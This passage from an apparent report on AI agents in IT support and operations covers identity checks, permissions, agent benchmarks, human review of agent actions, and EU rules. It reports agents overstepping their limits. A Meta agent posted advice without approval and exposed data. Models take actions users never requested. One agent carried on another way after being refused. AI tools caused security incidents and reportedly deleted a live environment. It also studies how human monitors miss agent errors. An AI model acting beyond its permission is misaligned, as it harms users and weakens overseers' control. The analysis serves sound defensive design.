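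The comparison can't catch an outdated article, because the answer still matches it. Rahman gives IT Brew the example of a company that changes vendors without updating its knowledge base. Like a suppression rule, each article therefore needs a named owner and an expiry date, after which the agent stops using it until the owner has checked it. The department should warn owners well in advance, or an article may expire while its owner is on holiday and leave the agent without instructions for remote access, for example. It should also withdraw an article as soon as the system it describes changes.

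### Advice that a person carries out

An agent that can only answer questions is safer than one that can act, but it can still cause harm. In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to The Information, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and engineers gained access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see.

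The exposure lasted almost two hours according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level.

A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response". The spokesperson also said that the engineer who followed the advice would have prevented the exposure by making other checks. That may be true, but publishing the response was itself an action, and the agent took it without approval. The post carried a notice that it came from a bot, but this evidently wasn't enough to make the engineer check the advice.

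A wrong answer is more dangerous when the reader has the permissions to act on it. Most employees who receive bad advice about access settings can't change those settings, but an engineer with wide permissions can expose a database by following the same advice. Access changes should therefore go through the approval gate even when a person makes them, and an agent's explanation shouldn't count as the second opinion.

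### Checking who is asking

The locked-out employee can't prove her identity by logging in. She could give her name, employee number and manager's name, but a stranger might find all three. It is safer to check her identity with something she registered before she was locked out, such as an app on her phone.

A failure at Instagram shows why the check also has to control where the reset link goes. High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted tool for helping locked-out users recover their accounts, could email a password reset link but failed to check that the address belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore supply their own address and receive a reset link for somebody else's account. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, they could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

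Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected in its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The breach began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher count, which may include accounts protected by two-factor authentication. Meta explained in its letter to Nebraska that its own numbers could also be too high, because the real owners may have made some of the password resets.

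The accounts of the cause differ too. Android Authority describes attackers tricking a chatbot, whereas Meta maintains that the AI tool worked as intended and that the bug was in separate code. Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI, but its explanation is plausible, and it is more worrying for IT departments because it means a better-behaved model wouldn't have prevented the breach. Moving the identity check outside the model is good design, but it gives no protection if the check is broken.

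A simple daily comparison might have caught Instagram's bug. For every completed reset, a program can compare the address that received the link with the one on file before the reset, and alert the security team if they differ. The department should also notify the user at the old address, where an attacker is less likely to intercept the message. Testers need to try the wrong address as well as the right one, because a system with Instagram's bug would pass every test that used the correct address.

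Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users authenticate again. A department should prepare the same three steps in advance, because switching off the agent doesn't remove an attacker who has already logged in.

Not every request needs a strong check. A department might start with these:

| Request | Harm if the user is an impostor | Check before acting |
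|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the office printer | Very little | Ordinary login |
| A software licence | Some wasted money | Ordinary login |
| A password reset | Control of the account | Confirmation on a device registered earlier |
| A replacement for that device | Control of the account and future resets | Identity check by trained staff, and a notice to the user's old contacts |
| Access to payroll files | Disclosure of salaries and bank details | Login on a registered device, and approval by the data's owner |

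The agent should also choose the least powerful action that solves the problem. If the employee only mistyped her password, unlocking the account is enough. Unlocking allows an attacker more guesses, but the attacker would still need the password, which a reset would make unnecessary.

Handing a doubtful case to staff doesn't remove the risk, because staff can be deceived too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Your Service Desk Agents Can't Out-Talk an AI*, an opinion piece, recalls that the criminal group Scattered Spider attacked Marks & Spencer and MGM Resorts by phoning service desks. The callers posed as employees and persuaded staff to reset passwords or move the second login check to the attackers' devices. The piece argues that staff judgement shouldn't be the final identity check, because AI can now imitate a colleague's voice. Staff must therefore require equally strong proof from anyone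 who fails the virtual agent's identity check and asks for a person. The hand-off record should show which checks the user passed, and this must come from the identity system rather than the model's summary.

### Whose permissions apply

A virtual agent often needs wide access because it serves everyone. It may be able to search the personnel department's files and give any employee access to any folder. If the software checks the agent's permissions but not the user's, every user effectively gets the agent's access. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. An employee can cause it by accident. For example, she might ask when her office is moving and receive a summary of a confidential plan to close it.

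Before the model receives any text, the search system should remove documents the user can't open. Telling the model to keep a document secret is a much weaker protection, because whatever it has read can end up in an answer. The filter also has to use current permissions. If it relies on last month's copy, someone who left the finance team last week can still get answers from finance documents.

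Even a perfect filter can disclose too much if the permissions are wrong. A salary spreadsheet may have sat unnoticed for years in a folder that all staff can open, because nobody knew where to look. An agent that searches every folder will find it in seconds. Starting with articles that their owners have approved for the agent is safer than starting with everything the company has stored.

For most actions, the permission should be the overlap of two sets:

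allowed actions = what this user may request ∩ what the agent may do

If an employee asks to join the finance folder, the broker that checks the agent's requests must confirm that she is allowed access or that the folder's owner has agreed, even if the agent is able to add her. The agent should send the request with a short-lived credential that identifies both itself and the employee, so the log shows who made the request and which agent carried it out.

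Account recovery is an exception because a locked-out employee has no working login for the agent to use. The agent therefore needs its own permission to reset passwords. That permission should cover only the account whose owner has just passed the identity check, and it should expire within minutes. It should exclude administrators' accounts, which need a separate procedure.

In IT Brew's *IT help desks face new challenges as workplaces go all-in on AI* (2026), Saoud Khalifah, who runs the AI verification company Ciphero, advises companies to ask whether an agent is read-only, because the dangers come when it can write. This is good advice for preventing damage to systems, but a read-only agent can still disclose confidential information, such as a closure plan.

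### How reliably agents follow policy

The best-known tests of these skills simulate customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to play a customer while an agent tries to help within a written policy. When the conversation ends, the test compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent that changes the wrong booking fails even if its answer is polite. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks.

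Its successor, τ²-bench, covers an airline, a shop and a telecom company. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks require the agent to refuse and others to make the right change. The telecom tasks most resemble IT support, because the user has to carry out some of the steps. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares this to joint troubleshooting, in which both the user and the agent can act. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists scores of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4, so the telecom tasks can barely distinguish the best models.

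The results are very different when the agent has to find the rules itself. Shi and colleagues built a simulated bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the agent learns of many tools only by reading the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best system, using GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks.

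Better search alone wouldn't have closed the gap. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have improved on both figures. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, which is based on the same work, Qwen3.8 Max scores highest at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. Its set-up may differ from the original, so better models may not account for the whole gain.

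A single score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in every one of *k* separate trials. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks, while another has a 60% chance of completing each task. Both score 60% on one trial. When they must succeed in all four of four trials, the first still scores 60%, but the second scores 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The first agent is far more useful because a department can give it the 60 kinds of request it handles and send the rest to staff.

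| Test and agent | Tasks completed, one trial | Completed in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, GPT-4o (2024) | Under 50% | Under 25% over eight trials (shop tasks) |
| Simulated bank, best results of Shi and colleagues | 25.5% | 13.4% over four trials |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% over three trials |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% over three trials |

The last two rows come from CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers agents outside IT support. GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead on one trial and clearly behind on three, so a buyer who looked only at the first column would choose the less consistent agent. Ambiguous requests, which IT users also make when they say "I can't get in", caused particular trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three trials on 46% of the ambiguous requests tested, compared with 80% of ordinary tasks.

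If every task in the simulated bank had the same 25.5% chance of success, an agent would complete a task in all four trials only 0.4% of the time. The best measured result was 13.4%, which suggests that agents complete some tasks dependably and fail others almost every time. A department can find out which of its own common requests an agent handles dependably by running each one repeatedly.

Another common fault is doing more than the user asked. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench and its successors, reports that many models complete the right action and then take others without permission. An agent may order a replacement card and also file a fraud dispute the customer never requested. At a service desk, an agent asked to unlock an account might also remove the employee's registered phone. The broker can prevent this by accepting only actions on a fixed list for the request.

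High scores on these tests don't prove that an agent is ready for a service desk. The users are simulated customers, and Shi and colleagues generated the bank's documents from one structured database to keep them consistent. A real knowledge base contains old articles that contradict new ones. A department should build its own test from past tickets, with names removed. It should score permitted and forbidden requests separately, because an agent that refuses everything could otherwise get a respectable score.

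Testing can miss an agent that sometimes grants dangerous requests. If an agent wrongly agrees to a reset once in 50 attempts, it still has an 85% chance of passing eight trials, and a determined attacker can try many more times with different wording. The broker therefore has to enforce the rule against unverified resets, because the wording of the conversation doesn't affect it.

### When staff must take over

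If an employee writes that she opened an attachment and her files now have strange names, a virtual agent might treat this as a question about file types and explain how to choose a program to open them. Her message fits that category, but it may also describe an attack that is encrypting the company's files, in which case the wrong instructions give it more time to spread.

Some conversations should go to a person however confident the agent is. The triggers for this handover should include a suspected security breach, lost data, a danger to someone's safety, a failed identity check on a risky request and any request for a person. An answer that has failed twice is another good trigger, as is a sudden rise in similar complaints. Software separate from the model should apply the triggers to the user's own messages, so that a mistaken summary by the model can't hide a warning sign.

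Broad triggers will send some routine conversations to staff. If 5 of 1,000 conversations are urgent and the triggers select 50, including those 5, staff will read 45 unnecessarily. At three minutes each, that takes just over two hours, which is little time to spend on catching an attack early. If the triggers selected 500, staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

Users also need a route to staff that doesn't depend on the agent recognising their problem. A button or phone number should stay visible throughout the conversation, and users shouldn't have to rephrase a question three times before they can use it. One Cursor customer told Goldman that support had sent the same canned reply several times, probably written by AI, without fixing her problem. She stopped using the product. An employee can't switch to another IT department, so she may instead borrow a colleague's login or send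 work files to her personal email.

A transfer isn't complete until somebody accepts it. If the service desk is closed, the virtual agent should give the user a ticket number and say when the desk opens. Urgent cases should go to whoever is on call. If nobody accepts the conversation within a set time, the system should alert a supervisor.

A member of staff who takes over from a virtual agent needs the user's original words, the articles the agent used, every action it attempted and the result of each. The model can add a summary, but staff must also receive the full conversation, because the summary may leave out details such as strange file names. Users sometimes type passwords or medical details into a chat, so the system should remove passwords and restrict who can open the record. Staff also need the authority to undo the agent's changes and to withdraw a bad article so that the agent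 doesn't give the next user the same answer.

### Containment and resolution

Sellers and managers often judge virtual agents by the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching staff. Cursor's Truell gave a similar figure in December 2025, saying that AI had automated roughly 80% of the company's employee support tickets (Fortune, 2025). That figure doesn't show how many employees had their problems solved.

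In an illustrative month, 700 of a virtual agent's 1,000 conversations end without a handover to staff. In 100 of those 700, the user later returns with the same problem or gives up, and in another 50 the user gets a wrong answer.

| Outcome | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Handed to staff | 300 |
| Contained, but the user returned or gave up | 100 |
| Contained, with a wrong answer | 50 |
| Contained and resolved | 550 |
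| Total | 1,000 |

The containment rate is 70%, but the agent resolved only 55% of the conversations. More than a fifth of the contained conversations ended badly.

Containment can rise while the service gets worse. Suppose the department hides the button for reaching a person, and 60 of the 300 users who would have used it give up. Containment rises to 76%, but the agent still resolves 550 conversations, and 60 more people get no help. A manager whose target is containment has a reason to hide the button. The department should make resolution the target instead, and report alongside it how many users gave up or came back.

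The department can count returning users fairly easily by linking conversations about the same problem within, say, seven days, including phone calls and visits to the desk. People who give up are harder to find, so the agent should ask users a day later whether the problem is solved and record the outcome as unknown if they don't reply.

Wrong answers are even harder to detect, because the user may leave satisfied. Reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of contained conversations. If 50 of 700 had wrong answers, a sample of 100 would contain about seven. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, or between 20 and 97 wrong answers that month. A sample of this size can reveal a serious problem but not a small month-to-month improvement.

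Reviewers must compare each answer with the current article and the account's log, because a fluent transcript can look correct even when the answer is wrong. They should take extra samples from new articles and risky topics, and report them separately so these samples don't distort the overall rate. When they find a wrong answer, they should search for everyone else who received it. A bad instruction in one article may have reached dozens of employees, most of whom have no reason to contact the service desk again.

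## How well people supervise automated operations

An IT department that requires human approval for a rollback, or asks staff to review a virtual agent's answers, relies on those people to notice when the AI is wrong. In three experiments published in 2026, reviewers stopped from 14% to 76% of the actions they should have refused. They did better when they could see more evidence, and worse after a long run of requests. None of the experiments took place during a real outage, when reviewers would be tired and in a hurry.

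### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

Suppose an agent asks an on-call engineer at 3 a.m. to approve the rollback of a payment service release. In thirty seconds, she can see that the request names the right service, but she can't find out whether the release changed the format of stored payments. To check that, she needs more time, as well as evidence beyond the agent's summary. She also has to know the payment service well enough to recognise a bad plan. Some laws require organisations to choose competent overseers, but competent overseers also need enough time to read the plan.

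The person supervising an agent must also be free to refuse its requests. If she has to justify every refusal to her manager but never an approval, she will probably approve too much. Her refusal also has to stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to agents, describes one who refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on another way and couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

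Finally, she needs another way to restore the service. If only the agent can carry out a rollback, refusing leaves customers unable to pay. Refusing is much easier if she has practised a manual procedure.

Many approval requests contain too little evidence. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without being able to see what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

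Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people decide when they see more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

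| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More evidence helped reviewers, but they took twice as long, found the work more demanding and refused slightly more good requests. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. Half of all requests in the test were bad, so reviewers had more reason to be suspicious than an engineer whose agent is usually right.

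### Bias and fatigue

In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by restarting the network because an agent wrongly identified it as the cause of a problem. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an engineer might assume that a service is healthy because the alert queue is quiet. An approval gate can't catch this error because there is no request to approve.

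Some evidence on automation bias comes from outside IT. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered general questions after seeing an AI model's two best candidate answers. On a set of low-confidence questions, seeing these answers made people more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

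Alert fatigue, which leads engineers to skim or ignore alerts, is also a serious problem for security analysts. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts may process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a tiny fraction correspond to confirmed break-ins. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa (2026) found 119 relevant publications since 2015, so the problem is much older than language-model agents.

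Approval fatigue is a similar loss of attention in people who must approve too many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it in users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Approval fatigue can do more immediate damage than alert fatigue, because an engineer who approves an action without reading it may break the service, while skimming an alert leaves the service as it was.

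### Bainbridge's argument about lost skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about loss of skill. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about industrial plant operators, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators then take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. But people keep a skill by using it, and the automation now does the everyday work that gave them practice.

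Bainbridge added that operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant as well as general skill. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act before forming that picture.

She was just as doubtful about asking people to watch the automation. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that monitoring requires an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. A human on the loop who watches an agent that rarely makes mistakes has the same problem.

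In IT, an engineer learns how a payment service fails by handling dozens of small incidents. If an agent resolves all of those, the first incident she handles alone may be one that the agent couldn't solve. The comparison with industrial plants is imperfect, because an engineer doesn't need the manual skill to work a valve and may have helped build the service. But if agents also write most of the code, she will learn less from building it too.

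Most of the evidence for skill loss among on-call engineers still comes from other occupations. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office-type work in which people using a fluent AI assistant felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. An IT department could measure the effect itself by timing engineers each year as they diagnose the same simulated fault without AI.

### Long sessions and rare errors

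The largest of the three experiments gave the worst result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

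Anthropic also tested its automatic classifier, a model that blocks risky actions, on the commands, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had caught six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so adding human reviewers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic used this study to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study and would probably have been more careful with their own projects. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had equally little at stake at the beginning and end of a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

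Reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. They had only 18 requests to read, all in plain language, and more than a third were unwanted. An on-call engineer might see one bad request in a hundred technical ones, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's test.

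### Studies of on-call engineers and security analysts

Studies of on-call engineers mostly measure speed. An, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested their incident assistant, Nissist, with 20 on-call engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer handled five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. Nissist cut the time to repair by 98.9% for the simpler incidents and 94.9% for the harder ones. It completed 77% of the simpler incidents and 53% of the harder ones without human help.

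These are old results from older models, but faster models won't give engineers more time to review a repair. A 98.9% cut in repair time would shorten a half-hour manual repair to about 20 seconds, which is hardly enough time for an engineer to read the plan. An and colleagues didn't report whether engineers noticed bad advice, so we can't tell from the study how well the engineers supervised Nissist.

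In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed eight on-call engineers at AWS for 17 weeks. Their assistant searched the team's runbooks and posted its first comment on an incident ticket after a median of 36 seconds. The engineers liked it, and other teams asked about it. But the average time to resolve automatically created tickets fell from 12.9 days in one week to less than a day five weeks later, then rose again to 8.8 days in the second half of the study. The study had no comparison group and only 232 tickets, so the assistant's effect on these times is unknown. D'Antonio and Xie also didn't measure how often the assistant was wrong or how often the engineers caught its mistakes.

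Security research has a similar gap. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a controlled study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. An IT department that wants to know how often its engineers catch an agent's errors will have to test those engineers itself.

### What a catch rate means for a shift

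In an illustrative case, an agent proposes 120 actions during a shift, and 10% of them are wrong. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still go ahead is

share wrong after review = share wrong before review × (1 − share of errors caught)

If 10% of 120 approval requests contain an error, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, about the share that people in Yan's study caught, leaves 4% of the requests wrong. A reviewer who catches only 20% leaves 8% wrong. At three minutes per request, both spend six hours on the task.

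| Reviewer catches | Errors caught, out of 12 | Errors carried out | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.2 | 4.8 (4% of proposals) | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 | 9.6 (8% of proposals) | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The second reviewer's department pays for six hours of checking and still carries out four-fifths of the bad actions, all of them recorded as approved by a person. Reviewers also refuse some good actions. If they refused 14% of them, as people with the best display did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, they would block about 15 of the 108 correct proposals, some of which might have ended an outage.

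Reviewing all 120 requests would take the engineer six hours, half of a twelve-hour shift. One incident would fill the other half, since Google once found that a single incident took about six hours including follow-up. If she spent only 33 seconds on each request, the median for the best display, she would finish in just over an hour. However, she might miss many more errors in technical changes than people did in simple office tasks.

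As an agent makes fewer errors, reviewing its proposals becomes less worthwhile and probably harder. If only 1% of the proposals are wrong, a reviewer who still catches 60% of the errors spends more than eight hours reviewing for each one she finds. She will probably also catch a smaller share, because after a week without an error she will expect the next proposal to be fine.

### Should AI be the first responder?

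If people are poor at approving routine actions, an IT department could stop asking them to do it. Boris Tane, who is building a product for this purpose, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that agents should receive all alerts first and page a person only for a problem they can't solve. He thinks alert thresholds and on-call rotations exist mainly to ration human attention. An agent doesn't need sleep, so a company could have it investigate thousands of weak signals that aren't worth waking an engineer for, such as a 3% rise in response times. The agent would close false alarms with its reasoning attached. For real faults, it would propose a code change for an engineer to accept or reject.

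Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about complex ones in which agents try a repair, make things worse and keep trying. People would join late and have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents themselves, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. He points to a talk by OpenAI about agents that caused security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by pursuing their goals in ways that a human colleague would not.

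Tane is right that many pages don't need an engineer's skill. In almost half of the severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied at Microsoft, staff only had to confirm that no repair was necessary. Some companies already use AI to respond to pages. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes the company's model as the first responder when the systems that test and release its software fail. In a survey of developers reported in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6% wanted AI to help them work out which services an incident affected and what might have caused it, but respondents didn't want it to repair live systems without human oversight.

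The weak point in Tane's plan is that the agent has to detect when it needs human help. The 2025 models that Kim and colleagues tested often misread their data, and an agent that does so confidently won't page anyone. Newer models diagnose faults more accurately, but OpenRCA's scoring doesn't measure whether they page someone at the right time.

Investigating many more signals could also wake engineers more often. If agents examined 10,000 weak signals a day and passed 1% to a person, engineers would get 100 pages a day.

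Tane proposes a two-week trial in which a team gives an agent read access, has it post its findings on the team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks, and counts how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The trial takes little effort and is safe, but it is too easy to pass. If the alert fires 200 times and only one is real, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will be right 199 times. Engineers who read its answer first may also repeat its one mistake. A fairer trial would include past incidents that were real, and engineers would record their own conclusions before seeing the agent's.

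Hochstein's scenario is a prediction. His main example, which comes from security, shows that agents can behave unexpectedly, but not how often they would make an outage worse. The AWS outage of December 2025 is closer to his scenario, if the *Financial Times* was right that an AI tool chose to delete a live environment. Good average results can't rule the scenario out, because he expects agents to succeed most of the time. For example, an agent might save 20 minutes on each of 990 small incidents a year, each affecting 1% of customers. That averages about 3.3 hours saved per customer. If the agent also turned one fault into a 12-hour outage for everyone that year, customers would lose more time than they gained.

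The evidence favours Tane on investigation and Hochstein on repair. Bilal and colleagues found much stronger support for agents that read data than for agents that change systems. Zhao and colleagues point out that evidence applies only to the component that was tested, so a year of good triage doesn't show that the same agent can repair a service safely.

Keeping a person involved can also slow the response to attacks and add work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation of 73 cyberattacks in which a model's verdicts led either to human review or to automatic action. With a person reviewing every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, and the person handled 76 reviews a day. Automatic action cut the median to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but contained only 17 attacks. It also led to about two wrongful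 actions a day, such as cutting off an engineer who was working on an incident. The human delays were simulated, so the result doesn't show how accurate real analysts would be.

Bainbridge suggested dividing the work by how quickly a failure becomes serious. Only an automatic response is fast enough if that takes seconds, but a person has time to work out what is happening if the process can safely wait several minutes. An IT department could let an agent make small, reversible repairs alone, but page an engineer at the start of any severe incident so that she can form her own understanding of the fault while the agent investigates. After one failed repair, the approval gate should block further changes by the agent until she allows them, so that she doesn't have to compete with it for control of the service.

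### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often and only when it matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. A dangerous action misclassified as low-risk would then run without human review.

Users may also give more thought to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. The difference is partly misleading, since users may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Approving a plan is an effective safeguard only if the agent follows it, so software has to compare each later action with the approved plan.

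Reducing the number of requests may not by itself make people more careful. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved the safest actions and left people with ten requests instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who saw every request. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of all unwanted actions, yet felt as much in control as the others. A senior engineer in an IT department should therefore settle as many rules as possible in advance with a firm yes or no.

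Showing evidence before the recommendation can reduce automation bias. It is better still for the engineer to record her own diagnosis before she sees the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to decide first. Recording a diagnosis takes time, so a team might require it only for severe incidents and risky changes. Explanations are less reliable, because they can make people trust a wrong answer more. They help when checking the answer is much easier than finding it, for example when a claim about memory use links directly to the graph. Some errors are hard to see even with good evidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using each of the two most detailed displays approved 7 of 30 bad requests when the violation depended on several linked steps.

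A department can also plant test errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention. It should change only the text that the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did, so that approving the request does nothing. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The department can reduce this risk by telling staff that tests happen, revealing each one right after the decision and leaving tests out of the agent's error record. It should never plant one during a severe incident.

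Planted errors give only a rough measure of the share of errors reviewers catch. If a team plants an error in one of every 50 requests and handles 120 requests per shift, it needs more than eight shifts to collect 20 results. If reviewers catch 12 of the 20, their true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The rate may also be lower in normal work, because people look harder when they know a test is coming.

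Drills without the AI are the main defence against loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. An on-call engineer could diagnose one minor incident per shift herself, with the agent's findings hidden until she has written down her own. Teams should also rehearse an outage that disables the AI, since a failed network or login service could take it down too. Drills cannot cover faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noted that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Managers who expect AI to save money may be reluctant to pay for this training.

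Rotating reviewers helps with fatigue, because a fresh reviewer can take over before the first one starts approving everything. The vigilance studies suggest that a person watching an agent that rarely fails should be relieved every half hour, which few IT departments could staff overnight. Departments would do better to monitor agents with alarms and rotate the people who review requests.

Sharing on-call duty among more people also gives each of them less practice. In a team of eight that rotates weekly, each engineer is on call for about six and a half weeks a year. With ten incidents a week, she handles about 65 a year, or six or seven if an agent resolves nine out of ten. A smaller team would give each engineer more practice but also more interrupted nights. LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) reports that Google tries to limit on-call work to 25%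 per engineer to prevent burnout. Keeping the team at eight and adding one realistic drill to each on-call week would roughly double the number of incidents each engineer works through herself.

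## What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires trained human overseers only for "high-risk" AI systems, and few AIOps systems or virtual agents qualify. EU rules on operational resilience affect far more of these tools because the rules apply to all the IT that a bank or cloud provider depends on, with or without AI. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them compulsory.

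The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. An IT department that buys a virtual agent is normally a deployer, but one that builds its own is also a provider.

Several dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the main binding rules for IT operations in the EU:

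| Rule | What it covers | Who must comply | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 (logs, oversight, deployers' duties) | High-risk AI systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) (telling people they are dealing with AI) | AI systems that interact directly with people | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4 (staff knowledge of AI) | All AI systems | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
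| DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act | A financial firm's IT, with or without AI | Banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial firms | 17 January 2025 |
| NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity | The IT of essential and important services, with or without AI | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | The date of each country's own law, due by 17 October 2024 |

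### When an AIOps system counts as high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III, point 2) includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as data centres and cloud services. An AIOps system falls under this point only if it is a safety component and the infrastructure is critical.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret both conditions narrowly. Infrastructure counts as critical only if a member state has designated its operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to make their first designations. A software vendor may not know which of its customers have been designated, but a designated customer can require a compliant system in its contract without revealing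 its status.

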